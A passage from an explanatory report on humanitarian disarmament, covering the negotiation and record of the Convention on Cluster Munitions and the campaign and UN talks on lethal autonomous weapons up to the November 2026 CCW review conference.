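Campaigners disagreed about whether to accept those terms. Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada wanted to demand a ban on "inaccurate and unreliable" cluster munitions, which they thought would attract more governments. Thomas Nash, the Coalition's coordinator, and Richard Moyes of the British group Landmine Action were among those who wanted to ban them all. Nash and Moyes thought that sorting the weapons into good and bad types would lead to failure. They wanted the treaty to describe the whole class broadly and ban it, with exceptions considered only afterwards.

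The draft that Peru circulated before the Lima conference in May 2007 partly settled the matter by banning whatever it defined as a "prohibited cluster munition", but governments with stocks took this to mean that the final treaty would cover only some types. In October Nash wrote to the seven governments steering the process and urged them not to divide the category. He argued that any government wanting an exception would then have to produce stronger evidence for it.

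The draft that Austria circulated before the Vienna conference in December took this approach. Its first article forbade using or possessing cluster munitions. The second defined them as munitions designed to release explosive submunitions, the official term for bomblets, and added "It does not mean the following". Below that were three entries, (a), (b) and (c), containing only dots.

A government that wanted to keep a weapon now had to propose wording for one of the blanks and persuade the others to accept it, or the ban would apply. This alarmed about fifteen governments, mostly American allies, that had counted on keeping their newer stocks. In Vienna, several of them argued that accuracy and reliability should decide which weapons were acceptable, and pointed out that the Red Cross objected to "inaccurate" and "unreliable" ones. The Red Cross delegation replied that those words described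 nearly every cluster munition and were never meant as a test for exceptions.

### The failure-rate tests

Owners of the M-85 bomblet relied on a failure rate of about 1 per cent. Ove Dullum, a scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, had seen similar results on a test range in 2006, but at a Red Cross meeting of experts in Montreux in April 2007 he reported that the rate in Lebanon was probably above 5 per cent. Asked why armies did not test bomblets in more realistic conditions, he answered that doing so regularly would leave Norway with a large unexploded-bomb problem of its own. When a Swiss official was pressed on why his government trusted its M-85s, he could say only that they were assembled in Switzerland.

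Dullum presented the full study in Vienna with Colin King, an independent bomb-disposal consultant, and Grethe Østern of Norwegian People's Aid. The UN's clearance centre in Lebanon had assigned her organisation sites known to contain unexploded M-85s. The three put the combat failure rate at around 10 per cent, compared with the claimed 1 per cent. At the higher rate, a shell with sixty bomblets leaves six duds on average instead of fewer than one.

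This was a study of one type of bomblet in one war, and Østern was also one of the Coalition's leaders. Under the CCW's approach, owners could have kept the weapon while asking for more research. Under the Vienna draft, the study only had to show that test results, the owners' main evidence, were a poor guide to performance in war. It did not have to establish a failure rate for every design. Britain, Switzerland and Slovakia kept defending self-destructing bomblets, but Borrie thinks most delegations had stopped believing them.

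### What the treaty exempts

In Dublin, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 30 May 2008. Governments signed it that December, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010. Members may not use, make, transfer or stockpile the weapons. They have eight years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, and must assist victims (Cluster Munition Monitor, 2013). The treaty still lets members take part in joint operations with states that have not joined, because American allies insisted on it.

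The blanks in the definition now had text in them. Two of the exceptions cover munitions such as flares, smoke, air-defence weapons and devices with electronic effects. The third allows a weapon with explosive submunitions, but only if it meets all five of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
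- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

The French "Ogre" artillery shell shows how strict the treaty's conditions are. It carries 63 bomblets, which is over the limit, and each weighs 244 grams, about a sixteenth of the minimum. The bomblets scatter over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres instead of detecting a target. The Ogre does have a self-destruct device. In the CCW, that would have been the main argument for keeping the shell, but the treaty bans a shell that fails any one condition. France withdrew the Ogre from service when it signed the treaty and said it would destroy its stock.

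The weapons that can meet the treaty's exemption criteria are advanced shells that release a few heavy submunitions, each with sensors that search for a vehicle. Germany already intended to replace its older stocks with such weapons. The exemption is the treaty's most awkward compromise, since poorer armies can rarely afford these shells. But it sets no maximum failure rate, so a government cannot use favourable test results to qualify.

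### Did the mine comparison blur the drafting?

The comparison with mines gave the drafters a model. Norway's first draft closely resembled the mine treaty, and many delegations in Vienna saw no reason to treat the two weapons differently.

Cluster munitions fitted the definition less well than landmines, because a landmine is designed to wait for a victim and a bomblet does so only when it malfunctions. Objecting to bomblets because they turn into mines therefore invites the reply that engineers should build better fuses, which is close to the answer the CCW gave on mines in 1996. The comparison also leaves out people hit during the attack itself, which suited the weapon's defenders. In June 2007 the American official Richard Kidd spoke only about the danger after a war, which he called "episodic" and manageable.

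The final text avoids most of this confusion. The limit on the number of submunitions and the single-target rule deal with the attack, and the two electronic features deal with the unexploded submunitions left afterwards. The comparison seems to have blurred the debate more than the treaty. The reversed burden of proof did much to correct the problem, because owners who had to justify each exception had to answer for both kinds of harm.

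Cluster munitions harmed fewer people than mines did. Handicap International, a charity in the Coalition, had confirmed 13,306 casualties by May 2007 and estimated that the true total was at least 55,000. It counted almost 98 per cent of the confirmed casualties as civilians. That share may be too high, since armies seldom publish their own casualties, but civilians still made up 87 per cent of the casualties recorded in 2025.

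### The rival protocol

The Oslo process also revived the CCW. In November 2007 its members, including the major powers that had avoided Oslo, agreed to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions. The talks continued until the review conference of November 2011, which considered a protocol, backed by the United States, that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and let states keep many newer ones.

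Supporters of the 2011 draft protocol argued that it would bind the countries holding most of the world's stocks, none of which looked likely to join the 2008 Oslo treaty. Opponents, many of which had joined that treaty, feared that the protocol would make respectable again a weapon that so many governments had just renounced. They refused to agree, and the consensus rule that had protected the major powers in 2006 blocked a text that the United States wanted.

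### Use, transfers and Lithuania's withdrawal

The treaty had 112 members in September 2026. Forty-two of them have destroyed their declared stocks, a total of 179 million bomblets, according to a Coalition statement published by Mines Action Canada (2026). That is about two-thirds as many as fell on Laos. The Coalition knows of no confirmed use by any member after it joined. Someone appears to have used cluster munitions in Mali, which is a member, and that case is unresolved. Mine Action Review thinks Russia's Africa Corps may have supplied them, and argues that Mali would be responsible even if the Russians had fired them.

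The record is much worse outside the treaty. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine, where both Russia and Ukraine use the weapons. The United States began supplying them to Ukraine in the summer of 2023, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania exits Convention on Cluster Munitions*, and Russia has fired North Korean ones. Thailand used them against Cambodia in 2025, and Iran used them against Israel in 2026. The Coalition found evidence of new production in nine countries, including Poland and Romania, two of the three that did not join the others in Oslo.

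Lithuania was one of the 25 states behind the Swedish declaration of 2006. Its parliament voted to leave the convention in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) calls this the first time a state has left a humanitarian disarmament convention. The five withdrawals from the mine treaty followed within a year. Lithuania's example may have made them easier, but all five countries also border Russia and were worried about it.

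The treaty's members held their third review conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026. CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) describes the five-year action plan they agreed on, which has stronger commitments on climate and the environment. A Cambodian official quoted in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026) reported that the conference condemned any use by any party. Members had adopted nearly the same words in Dubrovnik in 2015, according to the Cluster Munition Monitor (2016). Members now have less money to act on that condemnation. In Laos, the main project helping survivors had to close after the United States cut its aid.

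## How did autonomous weapons reach the United Nations?

Academics had been warning of the danger of autonomous weapons since 2004 with little response. In November 2013, only a year after Human Rights Watch had called for a ban, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold talks on the subject. They agreed even though armies had not yet used autonomous weapons, which meant campaigners had no injured people to show governments, unlike in the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions.

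### The early warnings

The most prominent of these academics was Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who began a press campaign with an article in the *Guardian* in August 2007. The University of Sheffield's *Shaping international policy and stimulating international public debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports more than 340 articles and broadcasts that featured him, in over 50 countries. The university, his employer, compiled the figure for an official assessment of its research and had reason to count generously, but he clearly had little trouble getting into the news.

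In September 2009 Sharkey founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. The American military had been predicting autonomous weapons in its plans since the early 2000s, but governments were not discussing them with each other. When ICRAC held a conference in Berlin the next year, the technology news site The Register (2010) wrote that "nobody serious" had taken any notice of Sharkey. Sharkey later said it had mostly felt like "shouting down a wind tunnel" (Wareham, 2013, *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*).

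Disarmament organisations were harder to persuade than journalists. In 2009 Charli Carpenter asked some of the organisations' leading figures about autonomous weapons. They replied that civilians in war zones faced far more serious threats, and one told her, "You don't need a norm for science fiction" (Duck of Minerva). Most governments had said much the same about blinding lasers in 1986.

Carpenter writes that no non-governmental organisation had autonomous weapons formally on its agenda as late as spring 2011. ICRAC was a non-governmental organisation, so she must mean the established ones. They had not formally taken up the subject even though a 2010 UN report had drawn on Sharkey's work. Philip Alston wrote that report as the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council.

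### Human Rights Watch calls for a ban

Autonomous weapons appeared in an internal planning memo at Human Rights Watch in October 2011. Mary Wareham, who later coordinated the campaign from there, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen for *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (2019) that colleagues passed the memo around for about a year "with no particular urgency". But Altmann, Asaro and colleagues recall in *Armed military robots* (2013) that Human Rights Watch approached ICRAC in February 2012 to discuss how its concerns related to the law of war. On 5 March 2012, Article 36, a small British group, publicly called for a ban. Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, two of the main strategists of the cluster munitions campaign, had founded the group in 2011.

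On 19 October 2012 seven organisations met in New York and agreed to form a coalition, according to the launch statement of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013). They included Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, Article 36 and Mines Action Canada.

A month later, on 19 November, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. Human Rights Watch (2012) argued that the weapons would lack the human qualities that restrain soldiers from killing civilians. The law requires soldiers to tell civilians from combatants, and commanders to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain. Compassion restrains soldiers too, though the law does not require it. Human Rights Watch also argued that victims would struggle to hold anyone accountable, which would weaken the law's power to deter.

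Much of this legal analysis came from the academics. Sharkey had argued for years that robots could not make either judgement, and the report cites him on 17 of its pages. Human Rights Watch added its reputation, its contacts and a concrete demand that governments ban the weapons before anybody built them.

Two days after the report, the US Department of Defense issued the first public policy of any government on autonomous weapons. The report cannot have caused it, because an organisation that size does not write a directive in two days. The directive requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steve Goose, the head of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, took the directive as a sign of hesitation in the country that worried campaigners most, although he noted that senior officials could override its limits. A commenter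 on Duck of Minerva argued that it was wrong to call the policy a moratorium, because it lets the department develop such weapons once three senior officials approve.

### The launch and the special rapporteur

About 65 campaigners from 30 organisations met in London on 22 April 2013 and launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots the next day. The launch gave the cause a single demand, a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, and gave diplomats and reporters one coordinator to contact. By the end of the year the campaign had 48 member organisations in 23 countries.

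Christof Heyns, Alston's successor as special rapporteur, dated his report 9 April, two weeks before the campaign's launch. Alston describes it as a follow-up to the 2010 report, so Heyns might well have written it without a campaign. The campaigners wanted a permanent ban, but Heyns asked only that each state stop developing and using the weapons until governments had agreed on international rules. Presenting the report to the Human Rights Council on 30 May, he warned of "mechanical slaughter" and asked for a "collective pause", according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*.

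The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots lobbied delegations at the UN in Geneva two days before the debate, according to its *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013). Twenty governments spoke in the debate, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The campaign's *Our first year of campaigning* reports that none of them disputed the urgency of the matter, and that only Britain publicly opposed a ban. Since this is the campaign's own account, it may make the governments sound keener than they were. But the governments had now formally discussed the subject, and each of the twenty had a position on record. Another 15 spoke on it by the end of October, when the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee finished its session in New York.

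### The CCW decision

The Human Rights Council could debate weapons but was not the usual place to negotiate about them. At the CCW's annual meeting that November the chair, the French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed three days of informal expert talks. Some governments wanted to change his draft. Gandenberger (2013) lists their requests in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots*:

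- India wanted a reference to the objectives and purposes of the CCW, and got it.
- Cuba wanted to delete the words "emerging technologies". Israel and the United States refused.
- China then suggested covering "existing" technologies as well. The chair did not include this.

On 15 November the parties agreed by consensus to meet for four days in May 2014 to discuss "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". The wording pointed the talks towards future weapons, although Goose had told the London conference that several countries already had weapons with a great deal of autonomy. Most governments also wanted to exclude remote-controlled drones, which were already in use.

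Campaigners in the room applauded when no government objected. But agreeing to short, informal talks required little of governments. According to the campaign, diplomats also wanted a new subject to keep the CCW from stalling like the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva forum, which had done no substantive work since 1997.

Human Rights Watch (2013) told the same meeting that it had been asking for several years for a mandate to discuss incendiary weapons. Its newer cause, autonomous weapons, had overtaken the older one. Part of the reason may be that armies already owned incendiary weapons, while governments could discuss weapons that did not yet exist without defending anything they had done.

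### Carpenter's gatekeepers

In *"Lost" Causes* (2014), Carpenter argues that issues seldom become prominent global causes without a gatekeeper's backing. She names two gatekeepers in the campaign against autonomous weapons. Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the Red Cross, acknowledged the issue in a speech in September 2011, and Human Rights Watch demanded a ban the following year. Other organisations then joined within months.

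Carpenter argues that a gatekeeper's power comes from its position in a network of organisations, and that the network also affects which causes it picks. A gatekeeper weighs how an issue would connect it to other groups and to issues it already works on. She used drones as an example in a reply to a reader on the blog. Campaigners tied drones and autonomous weapons to different communities, one concerned with preventing conflict and the other with the law of war. She thinks those ties help explain why autonomous weapons became prominent where they did.

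The researcher coded internet search results to measure which issues organisations worked on, and interviewed leading campaigners, according to *Researcher explores relative prominence of global policy issues*, a report of a lecture in the student newspaper The Observer. Her team coded 18 advocacy networks, and she followed three causes closely. Her 2009 interviews are especially useful because she held them while the gatekeepers were still refusing, so the reasons they gave don't depend on later recollection.

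### The professional-networks study

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think this gives the large organisations too much credit. They compared six campaigns, from landmines to autonomous weapons, and found that largely the same people ran them. Moyes worked for a mine-clearance charity and then on cluster munitions before co-founding Article 36. Wareham helped coordinate the landmine campaign in the 1990s and worked on cluster munitions and small arms at Oxfam before returning to Human Rights Watch. Goose is married to Jody Williams, who led the landmine campaign and helped found the one on autonomous weapons.

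In their account, such people take their skills and contacts from one organisation to the next and look for a new weapon that the old methods can be used against. Groups also compete to define a new issue first. Their account therefore has Human Rights Watch following Article 36, whereas in Carpenter's the smaller groups follow Human Rights Watch.

They also think Carpenter overrates the Red Cross speech. Kellenberger discussed cyberwarfare and drones before autonomous weapons. He said that the ability of autonomous weapons to spare civilians would depend on their sensors and programming, and asked his audience to consider their possible advantages. This was hardly a call for a campaign, but the memo at Human Rights Watch appeared the next month. Even a lukewarm speech may have made the subject respectable, though the dates alone cannot show whether it did.

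Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen used interviews, online career profiles and a count of links between organisations' websites. The link count is the weakest evidence. By that measure, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom was the best-connected member of the campaign, yet the phrase "killer robots" appeared only 28 times on its disarmament website, against 228 for "nuclear ban negotiations". The career histories are better evidence because they show that the same people ran one campaign after another, but they don't show why. None of the campaigners quoted in the study describes competing with other groups for control of the issue, so the researchers inferred that motive.

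The chronology also causes trouble for both accounts:

- Human Rights Watch contacted ICRAC in February 2012, before Article 36 made its public call in March. It was therefore not simply reacting to a rival, although it may have known what Article 36 was planning.
- Seven organisations had agreed to campaign a month before *Losing Humanity* came out, so the report did not recruit them. Personal contacts probably did. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen date this meeting to 17 November, but both the campaign and ICRAC's founders put it in October.
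- Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen argue that campaigns start when earlier ones release staff and money. The cluster munitions treaty took effect in August 2010. By 2012, however, many of the same groups were busy with campaigns against nuclear weapons and against explosive weapons in towns, as the two researchers themselves point out.

The two explanations are more compatible than this dispute suggests. Professional networks explain well how a few people who had worked together before came to meet in New York. Carpenter's account of gatekeepers better explains why the issue drew wider attention, since Sharkey had made much the same arguments for five years without starting a campaign. Neither explains much about governments, which had their own reasons to agree to talks.

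### What the first frame played down

ICRAC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did not describe the same danger, although ICRAC helped to found the campaign.

| | ICRAC, 2009–2010 | The campaign, 2012–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Armed robots, both autonomous and remote-controlled | Fully autonomous weapons only |
| Main concerns | International stability, faster warfare, a lower threshold for war, harm to civilians | Harm to civilians, machines deciding to kill, nobody accountable |
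| Remedy | An arms control regime, with a ban on autonomous weapons and limits on the range, numbers and payload of remote-controlled ones | A treaty banning fully autonomous weapons |

ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) proposed discussing a ban on armed autonomous systems, and most participants at its Berlin workshop endorsed one in 2010. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen are therefore not quite right to describe the later change as a move from regulation to a ban and credit it to Human Rights Watch and Article 36. The campaign instead dropped the rest of the arms control agenda, including the limits on remote-controlled weapons and the bans on nuclear-armed robots and robots in space.

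The worry about arms races remained, but further down the list. At the London conference, Sharkey gave six reasons for concern. The first three were that robots cannot tell soldiers from civilians, cannot judge proportionality and cannot be held responsible. A robot arms race came fifth, and the danger that swarms would interact unpredictably and set off a war came last. Goose also mentioned an arms race, but told the meeting that the moral argument would "carry the day". People recoil from the idea of a machine deciding to kill, a reaction he called the "ugh" factor and compared with the one that had helped to ban blinding lasers.

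Campaigners had good reasons to present autonomous weapons as a humanitarian problem rather than an arms race. Those who had spent twenty years on the law of war knew how to argue about protecting civilians. Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, "We don't do arms control." The humanitarian frame also suited the CCW, whose existing protocols are based on the same law. And a treaty to protect civilians is worth having even if the major powers refuse to sign, as the landmine ban was, whereas a treaty to stop an arms race does little unless the competing countries join it.

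Framing autonomous weapons as unable to recognise civilians had a weakness, which Kellenberger's speech had already exposed. A government could respond by promising better sensors, much as armies had once promised mines that switched themselves off. Better sensors would not answer the moral objection to letting a machine choose whom to kill, and better weapons would probably increase the danger of an arms race.

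In the May debate, many governments raised concerns that the weapons would spread to more states and armed groups. After the CCW decision, the commenter on Duck of Minerva argued that if the talks produced only a vague standard, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots should look for a forum that could also deal with a robot arms race. The campaign eventually gave the subject more room. Its *Campaigner's Kit*, updated in 2020, has a chapter by Sharkey on global security that covers arms races and accidental wars.

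## How far have the talks on autonomous weapons got?

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since May 2014. They have now agreed to write an "instrument", a diplomatic term for anything from a treaty to voluntary guidelines, but they have not agreed on whether it will be legally binding.

Every few years the parties to the CCW give their experts a new mandate. The mandates are a good record of how far the talks have progressed, because any government could have objected to any word in them.

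| Decision | What the parties told the experts to do |
|---|---|
| November 2013 | Hold four days of informal talks |
| December 2016 | Form an official group, explore the options and agree on recommendations |
| November 2019 | Clarify and develop parts of the rules that apply to the weapons |
| December 2021 | Consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures |
| November 2023 | "Consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature" |
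| November 2026 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

The experts' task became more concrete, moving from options to measures to an instrument, but the verbs in their mandates hardly changed. "Elaborate" was already in the 2021 mandate, and no mandate on autonomous weapons has contained "negotiate".

### Expert meetings and guiding principles

The informal meetings took place in the spring of 2014, 2015 and 2016. Diplomats heard from roboticists, lawyers and military officers but made no commitments. At the first meeting, only Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See asked for a ban.

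The fifth review conference, in December 2016, set up the Group of Governmental Experts. The group had to cancel its first session, planned for August 2017, because several governments had not paid their share of the convention's costs. It met that November instead.

The experts drew up ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019, and the parties adopted all eleven that November. According to the principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for decisions to use them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Under the principles, governments should also review new weapons for legality and consider the risk that terrorists will acquire them.

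The principles are not binding and mostly restate existing law, which is probably why Russia and the United States could accept them. The eleventh says that the interaction between people and machines should ensure that a weapon's use complies with the law. This principle is the closest to the campaigners' demand for "meaningful human control", the requirement that people keep real judgement over each use of force, but governments did not say how much control was enough.

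### The 2021 failure and the turn to New York

In May 2021 the Red Cross, the leading gatekeeper in this field, called for a binding treaty, almost ten years after its president first raised the subject in a speech. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to limit the rest.

Despite its support, the sixth review conference that December did not agree to begin negotiations. Many governments wanted to, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel were among those opposed. The parties gave the experts only ten more days of talks in 2022. When the experts met that March, shortly after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to approve the agenda, and the delegates had to hold the session informally.

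Austria then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly cannot make a treaty binding on anyone, but its votes show where governments stand. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution every autumn since 2023. The 2026 figures come from *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

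| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | That the CCW's experts finish their draft elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

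Support held steady over these three years while the request became much stronger. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and against the next two. In October 2026 it voted no alongside Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

The New York consultations lasted two days in May 2025. They were open to all UN members, including more than sixty that have not joined the CCW. Delegates could raise human rights and international security as well as the law of war. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. The consultations did not start work on one, and drafting stayed with the experts in Geneva.

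### The text of September 2026

The 2023 mandate gave the experts three years. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft known as the "rolling text" and revised it as the sessions went on. The CCW, the forum for the talks, was barely functioning. According to Reaching Critical Will, its annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, skipped the general debate and set the dates for the next year.

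The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch described it a week later to diplomats preparing the review conference, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. The agreed elements include:

- a description of the weapons that the rules would cover;
- a statement that the law of war applies to them, with related prohibitions;
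- a requirement for human judgement and control, and some detail on how people should exercise it;
- measures to reduce risk during development and use;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

In den Bosch called this "a monumental result", but Austria's delegate said it was well below Austria's expectations. He told the meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. He still thought the result was a solid basis for a treaty, and warned that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing.

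Russia welcomed the report too, but its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. He said autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. He wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions".

These positions were compatible with the same report because the experts had not settled the hardest question. They recommended that the review conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide the next steps by consensus.

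### Counting the supporters

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the next mandate provide for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on new weapons, proposed a slower draft mandate, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold reports that Stop Killer Robots insisted on a one-year deadline and called any mandate without a specified outcome "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

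How many governments supported a treaty depends on the question. The widest count is the 163 that voted for the General Assembly resolution, but that resolution mentioned only "an instrument", so a government could vote for it and still prefer voluntary guidelines. Other counts ask for more:

- Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) lists 130 states that have at some time expressed general support for a binding instrument. The group is the research arm of Stop Killer Robots.
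- The same page lists 76 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. But some of the 76 had not explicitly supported a binding instrument.
- An Irish-led statement of 22 October asked for a strict negotiating mandate and had 50 states behind it, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a report in the *Guardian*.

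Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the November conference, but Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument. Being open to negotiation commits a government to little, so the number of firm supporters was probably smaller.

At the start of the March 2026 session, just over 40 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the text. By the end of that week more than 70 had, according to WILPF, the women's peace organisation behind Reaching Critical Will. Much of the increase came from a group of African states that joined the call together. A joint statement is a commitment, but it does not show how hard each state will argue for it in the talks.

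The governments that speak most are more evenly divided. Automated Decision Research found that 26 countries made five or more statements in the formal discussions of that March session, with Russia speaking most often. Thirteen of the 26 supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

The campaign has an interest in reporting high numbers, and its researchers decide what counts as support. But the claim that most CCW members wanted a binding treaty does not depend on them. The Swiss government, which presided over the conference and had no reason to make its own result look weak, also said that a majority of states had asked for a binding mandate.

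### The review conference

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes this as a dispute over the rights of observers. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on reports by Politico and NPR, says that Russia kept out observers including the European Union, and that delegates continued informally to get around its veto. Russia had used the same tactic in March 2022.

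The United States then proposed five more years of talks, aimed at voluntary guidelines. The dispute was partly legal. Russia argued that existing law already covered the weapons, and treaty supporters replied, according to Jurist, that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind.

Schialer's plan for a binding protocol by 2028 had the backing of a clear majority early in the week. The final days took place behind closed doors, and the most detailed account of them is Løvold's. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the main points match the other reports. In his account, the wording shrank in stages:

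1. By Thursday evening, delegations had put the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark wording that is still in dispute. The alternatives included "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate".
2. On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law. Few delegates seemed to know what the term meant, since the CCW is itself a framework.
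3. That night the protocol became an instrument "containing binding and non-binding elements".
4. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared.

Negotiators announced the deal on 21 November. The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide its legal form only after the experts finish.

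Russia was the most visible obstacle. Its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. But two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Of these six, only the United States and Israel had voted against the General Assembly resolution three weeks earlier. It is unclear how many of them would have blocked a treaty mandate if Russia had given way.

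The supporters were divided too. France and Germany had joined the Irish-led statement in October, but at the conference France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because, as a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, they feared leaving with nothing.

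The weapons were also closer to everyday use than in 2013. Activists say drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Stanciuc writes that the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command only the month before the conference. A government with such a programme had more to lose from a treaty than when the talks began.

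### Verdicts on the result

Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a significant step forward because all the main military powers had accepted, despite geopolitical tensions, that there should be an instrument on these weapons. The ministry said the consensus rule had made an immediate mandate for a binding treaty impossible, and admitted that most of the work was still to come.

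Switzerland's view has some merit, because Russia and the United States voted in October against a resolution that asked for negotiations on an instrument, then in November let the conference decide to produce one. But Switzerland was defending a compromise that its own ambassador, Julien Thöni, had helped arrange with Schialer. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more guarded, praising a "significant achievement" but also speaking of a glass half full or half empty.

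The Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year. It regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for them (ICRC, 2026). Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delay put civilians at risk while armies were already using the technology. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

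The two sides disagree mainly about what to compare the new mandate with. The Swiss compared it with the CCW's earlier mandates, and by that standard it is the strongest so far. The Red Cross and the campaigners compared it with the treaty that most members wanted, which is no closer to being binding. Under the test the campaign announced before the conference, states should have rejected a mandate like this one, but the pro-treaty governments accepted it.

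Autonomous weapons have had public attention since about 2012 and formal discussion since 2013, the first two of the five steps of progress. They have not clearly reached the third, a negotiating mandate, because the experts' new mandate goes beyond discussion but stops short of negotiation. The September text lists elements for a future instrument and creates no duties itself, so it does not count as an adopted text.

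The absence of the word "negotiate" may matter less than campaigners fear. In 2007 the CCW agreed to "negotiate a proposal" on cluster munitions, but four years later it had produced no agreement. Even if Russia had accepted "negotiate" this time, the consensus rule would still have let any state block the final text. But without the word, supporters have no agreed goal to hold other states to, so in 2027 a delegation can argue for voluntary guidelines without going back on anything it accepted.

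Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW, as Norway did with cluster munitions. The October vote is only partial evidence that enough governments would follow, because they were voting on whether to ask the CCW to negotiate, not on whether to leave it. Britain told the September meeting that the CCW was "uniquely suited" to the subject, and Russia said that discussing it anywhere else would be counterproductive. For now, the official talks continue in the expert group, which is due to report in 2028.

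## Did the "killer robots" label and the Slaughterbots film change opinions?

In survey experiments, the name "killer robots" had almost no effect on what Americans thought of autonomous weapons. People changed their minds when they read that the weapons would protect soldiers or make fewer mistakes. Millions of people have watched the 2017 short film *Slaughterbots*, but most of the evidence for its influence comes from its makers and critics.

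### The label

Shortly before the campaign's launch in 2013, Gregory McNeal wrote in *Forbes* that Human Rights Watch was using "scare tactics" centred on the killer robot theme. Charli Carpenter saw that this claim could be tested, because the label can only be a scare tactic if hearing it makes people fear the weapons more.

The openDemocracy article *How scared are people of "killer robots" and why does it matter?* describes a YouGov survey that asked 1,000 Americans two questions. One asked how they felt about machines deciding whom to target. Half the respondents read a version that described robotic weapons in dry military language, and the other half read about "lethal robots". The other question asked whether they supported the campaign, which was described to half of them as "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" and to the other half as the "Campaign to Stop Killer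 Robots".

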